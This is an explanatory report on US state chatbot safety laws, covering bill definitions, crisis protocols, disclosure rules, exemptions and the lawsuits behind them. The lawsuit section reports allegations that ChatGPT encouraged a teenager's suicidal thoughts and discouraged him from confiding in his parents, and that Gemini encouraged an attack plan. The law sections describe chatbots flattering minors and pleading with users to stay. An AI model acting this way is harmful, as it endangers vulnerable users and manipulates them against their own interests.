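# US state chatbot safety laws and how technology companies shape them

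## What are chatbot safety bills, and why did states start writing them?

A chatbot safety bill is a proposed state law that places duties on companies offering conversational AI products such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. These bills typically require the company to tell users that they are talking to software, keep sexual or manipulative content away from minors, and follow a crisis protocol, which is a set procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, usually by referring them to a crisis service. US states began passing such bills in 2025. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, counts twelve states with a law on companion chatbots as of 1 September 2026.

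The companies that must obey these laws also lobby over what goes into them. A few words in a definition can decide whether a law covers ChatGPT or only companion apps, so it matters which kinds of chatbot legislators have in mind.

### Four kinds of chatbot

A companion chatbot sustains a human-like social or emotional relationship with its user. Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, is the best-known example. Legal definitions vary. California's 2025 law, which the government-relations firm MultiState quotes in *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026), covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can keep up a relationship over many interactions. New York's law of the same year covers chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and carry on a conversation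 about the user's personal life. A federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would cover chatbots that the company designed or marketed for companionship. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with corporate members, calls these tests capability-based, behavior-based and intent-based, respectively.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini help with homework, code and recipes, but will also talk about loneliness if the user brings it up. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a definition based on what a chatbot can do may cover these assistants even though companionship is not their main purpose. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions, which cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions, according to Tobey and colleagues. Some bills of this type use the term "conversational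 AI service", meaning publicly available software that mainly simulates human conversation.

A practical argument for the broader wording is that people tend to take their troubles to whichever assistant they already use. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a late-2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults. Among those who had used a chatbot to support their mental health, two thirds had turned to a general-purpose assistant rather than a dedicated app.

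Legislators mostly do not want to regulate customer-service chatbots. Of the twelve companion chatbot laws, all but Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions. But a shop's support bot may answer general questions or just chat, as well as handle orders and refunds, and many bills do not specify whether the exception depends on the bot's primary purpose.

States often regulate therapy chatbots in separate laws because the concern with them is unlicensed practice. Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 that prohibit AI from providing professional mental health care, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks like scheduling. Utah passed a law that year that allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and obey limits on advertising and on selling users' data.

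### One bill from draft to signature

Suppose a state senator wants to protect teenagers who talk to chatbots. The senator introduces a bill and, as its sponsor, usually decides which amendments to accept. The first draft may come from the legislature's lawyers, another state's statute, or a model bill, which an outside group or company writes for legislators in several states to introduce. In this example, the draft covers every chatbot and puts the duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public.

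The bill goes first to a committee, where many bills die without a hearing. This one gets a hearing, and parents, doctors, companies and lobbyists testify. A retailer complains that the draft would cover the help bot on its website, so the committee exempts customer service bots. The committee also changes the knowledge standard, which is how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor before the duties towards minors apply. The draft applied those duties whenever an operator should reasonably have known that a user was under 18, but the amended bill applies them only when the operator actually knows. A company that never asks users' ages therefore has much less to do to comply.

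The full senate passes the amended bill and sends it to the house, where it goes through another committee and floor vote. House members restore the original knowledge standard and add a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the law. The senate had wanted attorney general enforcement, which lets only the state's chief legal officer bring a case. Because both chambers must pass identical text, a few members from each meet in a conference committee and agree to keep the house's knowledge standard but remove the private right of action. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, usually with no chance to amend it further.

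The governor can sign the bill, veto it or, in most states, let it become law unsigned. Legislators can override a veto, though this normally takes more than a simple majority. Even after a bill becomes law, federal law can displace it, which lawyers call preemption.

Not all bills follow this path. Nebraska has only one legislative chamber, so it has no conference. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists committees rather than individual legislators as lead sponsors of the Iowa and Idaho chatbot laws. Arizona's legislature passed HB 2311, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). In New York, Senator Gonzalez's bill S9051 had cleared the legislature by late August 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The "B" in the law's final bill number, S9051B, marks the second round of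 Senate amendments. The law bans twelve categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### The lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company behind Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also named Google and Character.AI's co-founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Garcia's lawyers describe it as the country's first wrongful-death suit of its kind against an AI company, in a petition that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) on a later group of cases.

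A judge declined to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and Garcia's Florida case went on. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle suits that several families had brought over teenagers' suicides. Garcia's was among them, as Axios notes in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. A settlement ends a lawsuit without a ruling on fault, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

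The second case legislators often have in mind concerns a general-purpose assistant. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI chose not to cut off conversations about self-harm, though it had the technology to do so and used it on requests for copyrighted material. The suit claims wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

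These claims are still allegations. In February 2026 a judge of the Superior Court of California grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them together. The order makes no finding about whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, the newest brought by the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in The San Francisco Focal, a local news site. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. More suits are probably coming, because plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July to expect 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

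Some of the suits concern adults. Allan Brooks and Hannah Madden are suing OpenAI over harm they say they suffered. A father sued Google in early 2026, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times. Laws that protect only minors would not address some of these complaints.

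MultiState credits a handful of high-profile lawsuits and media investigations with spurring California's legislature to act. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that many 2026 bills closely match the complaints families and state officials made in court about human-like design that fosters emotional dependency and about missing age checks and parental controls. The dates suggest that *Garcia* played a large role and *Raine* a smaller one, at least at the start. New York enacted its first companion chatbot law with its budget in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued, and California's bill was already well on its way through the legislature by the time they did. *Raine* therefore cannot explain the first bills, though it may have added pressure late in California's debate and before the 2026 sessions.

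States could already go to court without new statutes. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The attorneys general accuse the company of breaking existing consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed companion chatbot laws by then, but none was in force yet. The new statutes add specific duties, so a state can point to a missing crisis protocol without first persuading a court that a design choice was deceptive or unfair.

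### How many young people are affected

Survey evidence on young people's chatbot use is more limited than the political attention might suggest, particularly for emotional support. Peart and colleagues cite the most relevant figure, from a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 13.1% had used AI assistants for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, so the rate for minors must be well below the overall figure. If each year of age carries about equal weight in the sample, roughly 7% of 12- to 17-year-olds had sought such advice from AI, or well over a million children nationwide.

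Ordinary use is far more common. The plaintiffs' petition in the OpenAI cases cites Pew Research as finding that twice as many teenagers said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. According to the families, the trouble can begin with schoolwork. The Lebanese boy reportedly started using ChatGPT for school in 2023.

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, counting all ages, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so that would be about a million people a week worldwide. People already in crisis may seek out someone or something to talk to, so the estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, but it does explain why nearly every chatbot bill includes a crisis protocol.

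### From five laws to more than a hundred bills

Five states enacted chatbot-specific laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. Only California's and New York's laws specifically addressed companion chatbots. Maine's law requires businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, Utah's concerns mental health chatbots, and New Hampshire's prohibits certain online services from encouraging children towards sex, drugs, self-harm or violence.

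The number of chatbot bills then jumped, and in March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 in 34 states, along with three federal proposals. About half targeted companion chatbots. Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills and Republicans 46%, an unusually even split for technology regulation. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed "nearly 126" bills in 37 states. The startup advocacy group Engine, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), counts more than 1,500 AI bills of all kinds in 45 states that year, so about one in twelve concerns chatbots.

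Most of these bills failed or are still waiting. In late August Gluck and Fryc listed sixteen signed chatbot laws from fifteen states, eleven of them from 2026. Tobey and colleagues count only twelve states because they leave out Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, whose laws are not about companion chatbots. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. Hochul signed the New York bill in October, as ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These two bring the 2026 total to at least thirteen laws, or about one for every ten bills.

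Only the companion chatbot laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force on 1 September. The other nine take effect during 2027.

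## What must chatbot companies do under the enacted laws?

California's SB 243 is a good starting point because it is short and most later laws contain some version of its main duties. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists its effective date as 1 January 2026. Some of its duties protect all users, while others protect only users the operator knows are minors.

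In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) compares California's SB 243 with two laws from March 2026, Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, and finds SB 243 the most limited of the three. California has since passed a much longer law, SB 1119, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces the enacted text on its page *SB 1119* (2026).

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

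The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to give "a clear and conspicuous notification" that a companion chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A well-known AI assistant may never meet that condition, though an invented character with a human name and life story might. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also remind the minor "at least every three hours" to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must separately warn all users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

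The three-hour rule applies to "continuing" interactions, and Gluck points out that the law does not define how long a pause must last to restart the three hours. A teenager who stops for dinner and comes back might never see the reminder.

Washington's law requires the notice for all users, regardless of what a reasonable person would believe, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour for minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks. Washington doesn't require a break reminder. Oregon, like California, requires a notice to minors every three hours with a suggestion to take a break. Gluck thinks some companies may show hourly notices to everyone because that is simpler than running two schedules.

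Hawaii's Act 248, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), gives operators two options for minors. They can show a notice at the start of each session and an hourly reminder to take a break, or they can display "a persistent visible disclaimer". Operators that choose the disclaimer never have to interrupt a long conversation or suggest a break, although the disclosure must still be clear and conspicuous.

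The remaining states mostly use the same two intervals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut and Georgia, like Washington, require notices every three hours for everyone and every hour for minors. Colorado, Iowa, Rhode Island and New York's 2025 law require them every three hours for all users. Idaho and Nebraska require a general notice for everyone and repeat notices every three hours for minors.

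### Responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm

The crisis protocol in SB 243 covers users of all ages. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a "protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot must show a notification that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", though the law does not name any.

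New York imposed a similar duty two months earlier. Its first companion chatbot law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and promptly direct the user to a crisis service, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

Oregon's law is more specific about the referral, which must include contact information and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. The operator can offer a user under 25 a youth line instead. If the user keeps talking about self-harm after the referral, the operator must use "clinical best practices" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention". Gluck notes that the law does not define "additional intervention", so one company might only send a second, firmer message while another hands the conversation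 to a trained person.

Washington's law covers a wider range of harms. An operator's protocol must also detect signs of eating disorders, and operators must take reasonable measures to prevent content "encouraging or describing how to commit self-harm". The word "describing" covers a chatbot that explains a method in neutral terms without encouraging anyone to use it. Gluck expects some difficulty with eating disorders, since operators will have to distinguish harmful talk about food from ordinary health questions.

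Hawaii's law requires the protocol to include "reasonable efforts" to refer the user to crisis services. It also requires companies to keep the chatbot from passing as human when someone is seeking help in a crisis. Another clause requires reasonable measures against outputs that encourage a user to seriously injure somebody else. That clause protects adults as well as minors, so it would apply to the kind of conduct alleged in the father's suit against Google over Gemini.

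California's SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, goes further for children. When an operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless this risks serious harm to the child), give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators would have to alert parents, but the enacted text allows them to offer the helpline connection instead.

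Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent, where practicable, and must keep the relevant chat records for at least three years. Without the record-keeping rule, families who sue over a child's death would depend on whatever records the company happened to keep.

### Sexual content, romance and claims of sentience

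SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from showing known minors "visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly telling them to engage in such conduct. On a plain reading, this does not cover written sexual role-play in which the chatbot never tells the minor to do anything. The law also does not mention romance. A later bill would have replaced the clause with a broader ban on sexually explicit material, but the bill went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

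Hawaii's law also covers statements that "sexually objectify the user", which it defines as sexual comments about the user's body or appearance. It has no general ban on romantic role-play with minors or on claims of sentience. Colorado's HB26-1263 does require measures against simulated romantic companionship with minors, according to the automated summary in BillTrack50's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Idaho and Nebraska also restrict human-like emotional behavior, and the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists the same duties for both states. Nebraska's legislature folded its chatbot bill, LB 1185, into LB 525.

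From July 2027, SB 1119 requires California operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". The requirement also covers obscene material, claims to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", claims to understand the child through a special relationship, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

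New York's S9051B is the strictest on this point because it bans "unsafe" features outright, while most states require reasonable measures. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, written before Hochul signed the bill, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, simulate companionship, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It also may not flatter the user, ask unprompted emotional questions, or present anything as its personal opinion.

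A minor in New York could still use a chatbot for algebra or history questions, but a product like Character.AI would have to drop most of the features that make it a companion. The law may also affect ordinary assistants if its definition covers them. For example, a chatbot might tell a 14-year-old, "I think your second paragraph is stronger," which sounds like a personal opinion and perhaps like flattery. Gluck told LaCasse that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

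According to Fox Rothschild, New York's limit on memory bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This prevents a companion chatbot from building up an intimate profile of a child. Read literally, it could also prevent a chatbot from being more careful with a teenager who mentioned self-harm the day before. SB 1119 has a similar restriction but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

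### Rewards, flattery and time limits

Some chatbot apps give users points, badges or new features for continuing to talk. Rewards that come at unpredictable intervals are called variable rewards, and they can encourage longer use in much the same way as a slot machine. SB 243 does not regulate them, and its only measure addressing long sessions is the break reminder.

Hawaii prohibits operators from giving known minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the intent is to increase engagement. A company's intent may be hard to prove without internal documents or testimony. A second clause, which bars the chatbot from producing outputs "to discourage disengagement", does not require that proof. A companion chatbot that responds to "goodnight" with a plea to stay would probably violate this clause.

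Washington and Oregon also limit engagement techniques, which Gluck describes as one of the main ways their laws go beyond SB 243. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Washington's limits cover sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise.

SB 1119 covers many techniques but does not mention variable rewards. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, telling a child to come back often, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The chatbot also may not ask for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

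The same law limits how long children can talk to a companion chatbot. By default, a session ends after one hour, a child gets no more than two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots, and push notifications are off. These time limits are much easier to check than a ban on flattery, since an investigator can open a child's account and time the sessions. But the daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a teenager could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then move to another's.

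Advertising also gives companies a reason to want long conversations. SB 1119 prohibits operators from using personal information from children's chats to target ads at them, and from selling that information. Operators may still show age-appropriate ads related to a product the child has shown interest in during the session, if they label the ads.

### Tools for parents

SB 243 does not require parental controls. Hawaii requires operators to "make tools available" that let minors and their parents manage screen time and account settings, but it does not specify the default settings. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws also require parental tools. Such requirements may do little for families that never open the settings menu.

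SB 1119 requires protective default settings that only a parent can change. These include the time limits, the block on notifications, and a block on persistent memory, which is the chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones. Users aged 16 and 17 can still save and resume old chats if the operator does not use them to build lasting profiles. Parents can loosen or tighten each setting, and they can block a child under 16 from using the chatbot at all. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

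Operators must also promote the controls to parents. By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, they must test the interface with representative groups of children and parents to see whether people can find and use the safety features.

Linked accounts reduce children's privacy. A teenager may hesitate to mention abuse or self-harm if a parent could find out. SB 1119 deals with this partly by requiring operators to tell children with linked accounts, in language suited to their age, that a parent may receive an alert.

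### Posing as a mental health professional

Hawaii's law, unlike SB 243, addresses chatbots that present themselves as therapists. For users of all ages, an operator may not "cause or program" a companion chatbot to indicate that it is "designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care". The Future of Privacy Forum records restrictions on health services in the 2026 laws of six other states (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska). Colorado's restrictions also cover other licensed professions, such as law and finance.

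Hawaii's wording leaves two gaps. If a user invents a therapist character and the chatbot plays along, the operator can argue that it did not cause or program the chatbot's claim to be a therapist. The clause also does not stop a chatbot from giving therapy-like advice as long as the chatbot does not claim to be a professional service.

For children, SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" the child's physical, mental or behavioral health. Products designed for that purpose are exempt if the federal Food and Drug Administration regulates them as medical devices and the federal health privacy law covers them. The rule closes the second gap in Hawaii's approach, but operators will find it difficult to tell what counts as treatment. A chatbot can presumably still listen to an anxious 13-year-old and suggest talking to a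 school counselor, but offering a breathing exercise might count as treatment.

### Reports and audits

From 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must post data from them online.

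Hawaii will require operators to send a nearly identical report to the state's behavioral health administration from 1 January 2028. In Colorado, operators will report to the attorney general, whose office publishes the data. Oregon requires companies to post an annual report on their websites by 31 December. Washington doesn't require a separate annual report, but operators must publish the previous year's number of referrals on their websites and in their apps.

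A count of referrals is hard to interpret by itself. A high number could mean that many users are in distress, that the detection system is oversensitive, or that the chatbot is popular. None of these reports would show how many users mentioned suicide and received no referral.

Under SB 1119, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and document what it did to reduce them. An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release if the chatbot comes out later, and then every two years. The attorney general gets a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a "high-level summary". Until 2032, the audit rule exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million. OpenAI and Google are far above that threshold, but many smaller companies specializing in companion apps are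 probably below it.

### One conversation under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old girl starts talking to a companion chatbot at 6 pm. At 8:30 she mentions hurting herself, and she keeps chatting until 10. The operator knows her age.

Under California's SB 243, as it stands in December 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot must tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, the chatbot must remind them to take a break and that it is not human. If a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must refer the user to a crisis service. The operator must also have a protocol designed to keep the chatbot from producing self-harm content. The law does not require the operator to contact a minor's parents, end the conversation or check on the user later. The operator must include the crisis referrals in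 the total it reports in 2027.

From January 2027, Washington's HB 2225 will require the operator to show a minor who starts chatting at 6 pm a notice at the start and then at least once an hour. If she mentions self-harm after the 8 pm notice, the chatbot must refer her to crisis resources. The operator must also have reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing methods. The notices continue at 9 and 10 pm. No rule requires the operator to suggest a break, and its protocol for responding to self-harm need not involve her parents.

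Under SB 1119, from July 2027, the conversation would normally stop at 7 pm. She could come back for one more hour that day. If her parents have lifted both limits, she can talk until 10, and the operator must remind her from time to time that she is talking to AI, though the law does not say how often. When she mentions self-harm, the chatbot must promptly refer her to a crisis service. The operator must also decide whether the threat is credible and imminent. If it decides the threat is both, it must alert a parent through a linked account or offer her a direct connection to a helpline. Otherwise, the referral may be enough.

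California's two laws may leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. It sets no later date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026. The replacement duties start six months later. If the girl had the same conversation in February 2027, she would still get the crisis referral, but neither law would appear to require the break reminder, the automatic AI disclosure or the limits on sexual content. This is probably a drafting oversight, and companies can easily leave their existing safeguards running.

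### The enacted laws and their dates

The table covers chatbot safety laws signed by early December 2026. It leaves out the Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy and some narrower chatbot provisions in New York's 2026 budget (S9008C). The duties listed for Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island come from the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker.

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties |
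|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | 2025 | In force | Mental health chatbots only: AI disclosure, limits on advertising and data sales |
| Maine LD 1727 | 2025 | In force | Businesses must disclose that a customer is dealing with a machine |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | 2025 | In force | Certain online services may not encourage children towards sex, drugs, self-harm or violence |
| New York S3008C | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 | AI notice every three hours; crisis protocol |
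| California SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026; reports from 1 July 2027 | AI disclosure; crisis protocol; three-hour reminders and sexual content limits for known minors; annual reports |
| Washington HB 2225 | Late March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI notice every three hours, hourly for minors; crisis protocol including eating disorders; limits on engagement techniques |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Three-hour reminders for minors; crisis protocol with further intervention; limits on engagement techniques; annual reports |
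| Idaho SB 1297 | Spring 2026 | 2027 | Three-hour reminders for minors; crisis protocol; parental tools; limits on emotional behavior and health services |
| Nebraska LB 525 | Spring 2026 | 2027 | Same main duties as Idaho |
| Colorado HB26-1263 | 29 May 2026 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours; crisis protocol; limits on sexual and romantic content for minors; no posing as a licensed professional; annual reports |
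| Connecticut SB 5 | By July 2026 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours, hourly for minors; crisis protocol; limits on health services |
| Georgia SB 540 | By July 2026 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours, hourly for minors; crisis protocol; limits on health services |
| Iowa SF 2417 | By July 2026 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours; crisis protocol; limits on health services |
| Rhode Island SB 2195 | By July 2026 | 2027 | AI notice every three hours; crisis protocol |
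| Hawaii Act 248 (SB 3001) | 14 July 2026 | 14 July 2026; reports from 1 January 2028 | Hourly reminders or permanent disclaimer for minors; crisis protocol; limits on variable rewards; parental tools; no posing as mental health care; annual reports |
| California SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | Mainly 1 July 2027; audits by 1 January 2029 | Risk assessments; time limits and parental controls; limits on romance, sentience claims and flattery; audits |
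| New York S9051B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Twelve categories of prohibited features for minors; age assurance |

BillTrack50 lists 12 August 2026 as the effective date of Colorado's law, while Tobey and colleagues place it among the laws that take effect in 2027. Both could be right if the act formally took effect in August and the operators' duties begin later.

Several other states came close to enacting chatbot laws. Besides the bill that Arizona's governor vetoed, the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker lists Utah's HB 438 as inactive. That bill would have required hourly break reminders for minors, and without it Utah has only its 2025 law on mental health chatbots. Bills that had passed at least one chamber also stalled in Maine, Maryland and Oklahoma. Tennessee does not appear among the tracker's enacted laws or the bills that had passed a chamber.

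By late August, Michigan's SB 760 and Pennsylvania's SB 1090 had each passed one chamber. New York's legislature had also approved S9408, a separate bill on chatbots in toys.

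## Which clauses decide who is covered and who can sue?

From July 2027, Nebraska's chatbot law will require the Gemini app to have a crisis protocol for situations such as a teenager saying they want to die. If the teenager sends the same message to Meta AI inside WhatsApp, the law probably requires nothing of Meta because of a nineteen-word exemption. Other short clauses determine how sure a company must be of a user's age, how hard it must try to prevent harm, who can sue it and what it might have to pay.

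The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) contains all of these clauses in about two printed pages, so it is convenient for comparison. The governor approved it on 14 April 2026. Its chatbot part, which comes after an unrelated law on farm data in the same bill, takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Simulated conversation or simulated relationship

Nebraska's law covers software that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", whether or not users form a bond with it. ChatGPT and Gemini both appear to fit. But the act does not define "primarily", so a company could argue that its assistant mainly answers questions and writes code, and that conversation is only the means. A court that accepted this argument would limit the law to little more than companion apps, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that never mentions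 companionship.

Coverage under Hawaii's law does depend on the relationship a chatbot simulates. The Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026), which became Act 248, defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship". To meet this definition, as in New York's 2025 law, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Because "and" joins these features, a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions seems to fall outside the law, even if it remembers earlier sessions.

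General-purpose assistants rarely start a conversation by asking "How have you been feeling?" Even a companion app might fall outside Hawaii's law if its operator removed such questions. Children may be better off without the questions, but they would also lose the law's crisis protocol and limits on sexual content. California's SB 243 is harder to avoid this way because its definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of doing.

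Companies object that broad definitions also cover ordinary business software. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, testified against SB 316 before an Illinois House committee in May. It said a productivity app that learns a user's work preferences would count as an "AI companion" under the bill. But NetChoice also described the definition as applying to systems designed to simulate "ongoing human-like relationships", which few productivity apps are designed to do.

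Customer service bots pose a more serious problem. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) finds that neither Oregon's nor Washington's law clearly distinguishes companion chatbots from service bots that remember information about customers and personalize their answers.

### Narrow tools, business software and voice assistants

Nebraska's broad definition has seven exemptions: features within other software, products for developers or researchers, narrow-topic tools, business products, voice assistants, internal company tools and customer service bots. The customer service exemption was not in the original chatbot bill, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026). The exemption applies only to bots that a business uses "solely" for customer service or "strictly" to give information about its products and accounts, so a shop's bot that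 also answers questions about the weather might not qualify.

The narrow-topic exemption covers a program "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic". An algebra tutor qualifies, and arguably so does a diet coach, whose users may include teenagers with eating disorders.

Colorado's HB26-1263 has a similar exemption, but Representative Sean Camacho, one of its sponsors, added a condition on the House floor. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* exempts a bot only if it is also unable to produce sexually explicit content or "maintain dialogue related to suicidal ideation or self-harm". A diet coach built on a general-purpose model would probably not qualify unless the company had blocked such conversations.

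Colorado's attorney general is also writing rules to explain the law. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives examples of narrow tasks: answering a billing question, scheduling an appointment or reporting the status of a purchase.

Nebraska's exemption for business software covers anything "primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities". A supplier of companion characters that other companies offer under their own brands might claim this exemption, since all its customers are businesses. Colorado's exemption probably would not help such a supplier because it applies only to purposes such as productivity, internal research, training and technical assistance. Under the draft rules, the department would also consider whether any consumer can use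 the interface. Both states probably exempt a version of ChatGPT sold for office work, but not the version available to the public.

Nebraska also exempts a program that works as a "voice-activated virtual assistant for a consumer electronic device". This made sense when voice assistants mostly set timers and played music, but an assistant that runs on a modern language model can talk with a child for hours, and the exemption doesn't limit what they can talk about. The law might therefore cover Gemini when a teenager types into the app but not when the teenager talks to it through a smart speaker.

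Colorado's House allowed the exemption only for voice assistants that could not produce sexually explicit content or "maintain" dialogue about suicide or self-harm. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* replaced "maintain" with "encourage". An assistant could then discuss suicide with a child at length and still be exempt, as long as it did not encourage the discussion. The amendment also removed the words "narrowly tailored" from an exemption for educational tools.

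### Chatbots inside other apps

Nebraska's embedded-feature exemption applies to "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" that is not itself a conversational AI service. That last condition must describe the surrounding app, because if it described the chatbot, the clause would exempt only features the law never covered.

Critics say that this clause exempts Gemini and Meta AI, and they are partly right about Gemini. When Gemini drafts a reply inside Gmail, it is a feature of an email program, so Google has no duties under Nebraska's law for that use. The stand-alone Gemini app is not a feature of another program, so the exemption does not apply to it.

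Google Search is harder to classify. A short AI summary above the results is plainly a feature of a search engine. A chat-style page within Search looks more like Gemini, and Nebraska's attorney general could argue the page is a separate "web interface". Under a different clause, search engines are not operators "solely because they provide access" to a chatbot. That would protect Google when Search links to another company's chatbot, but not when Google makes its own chatbot available.

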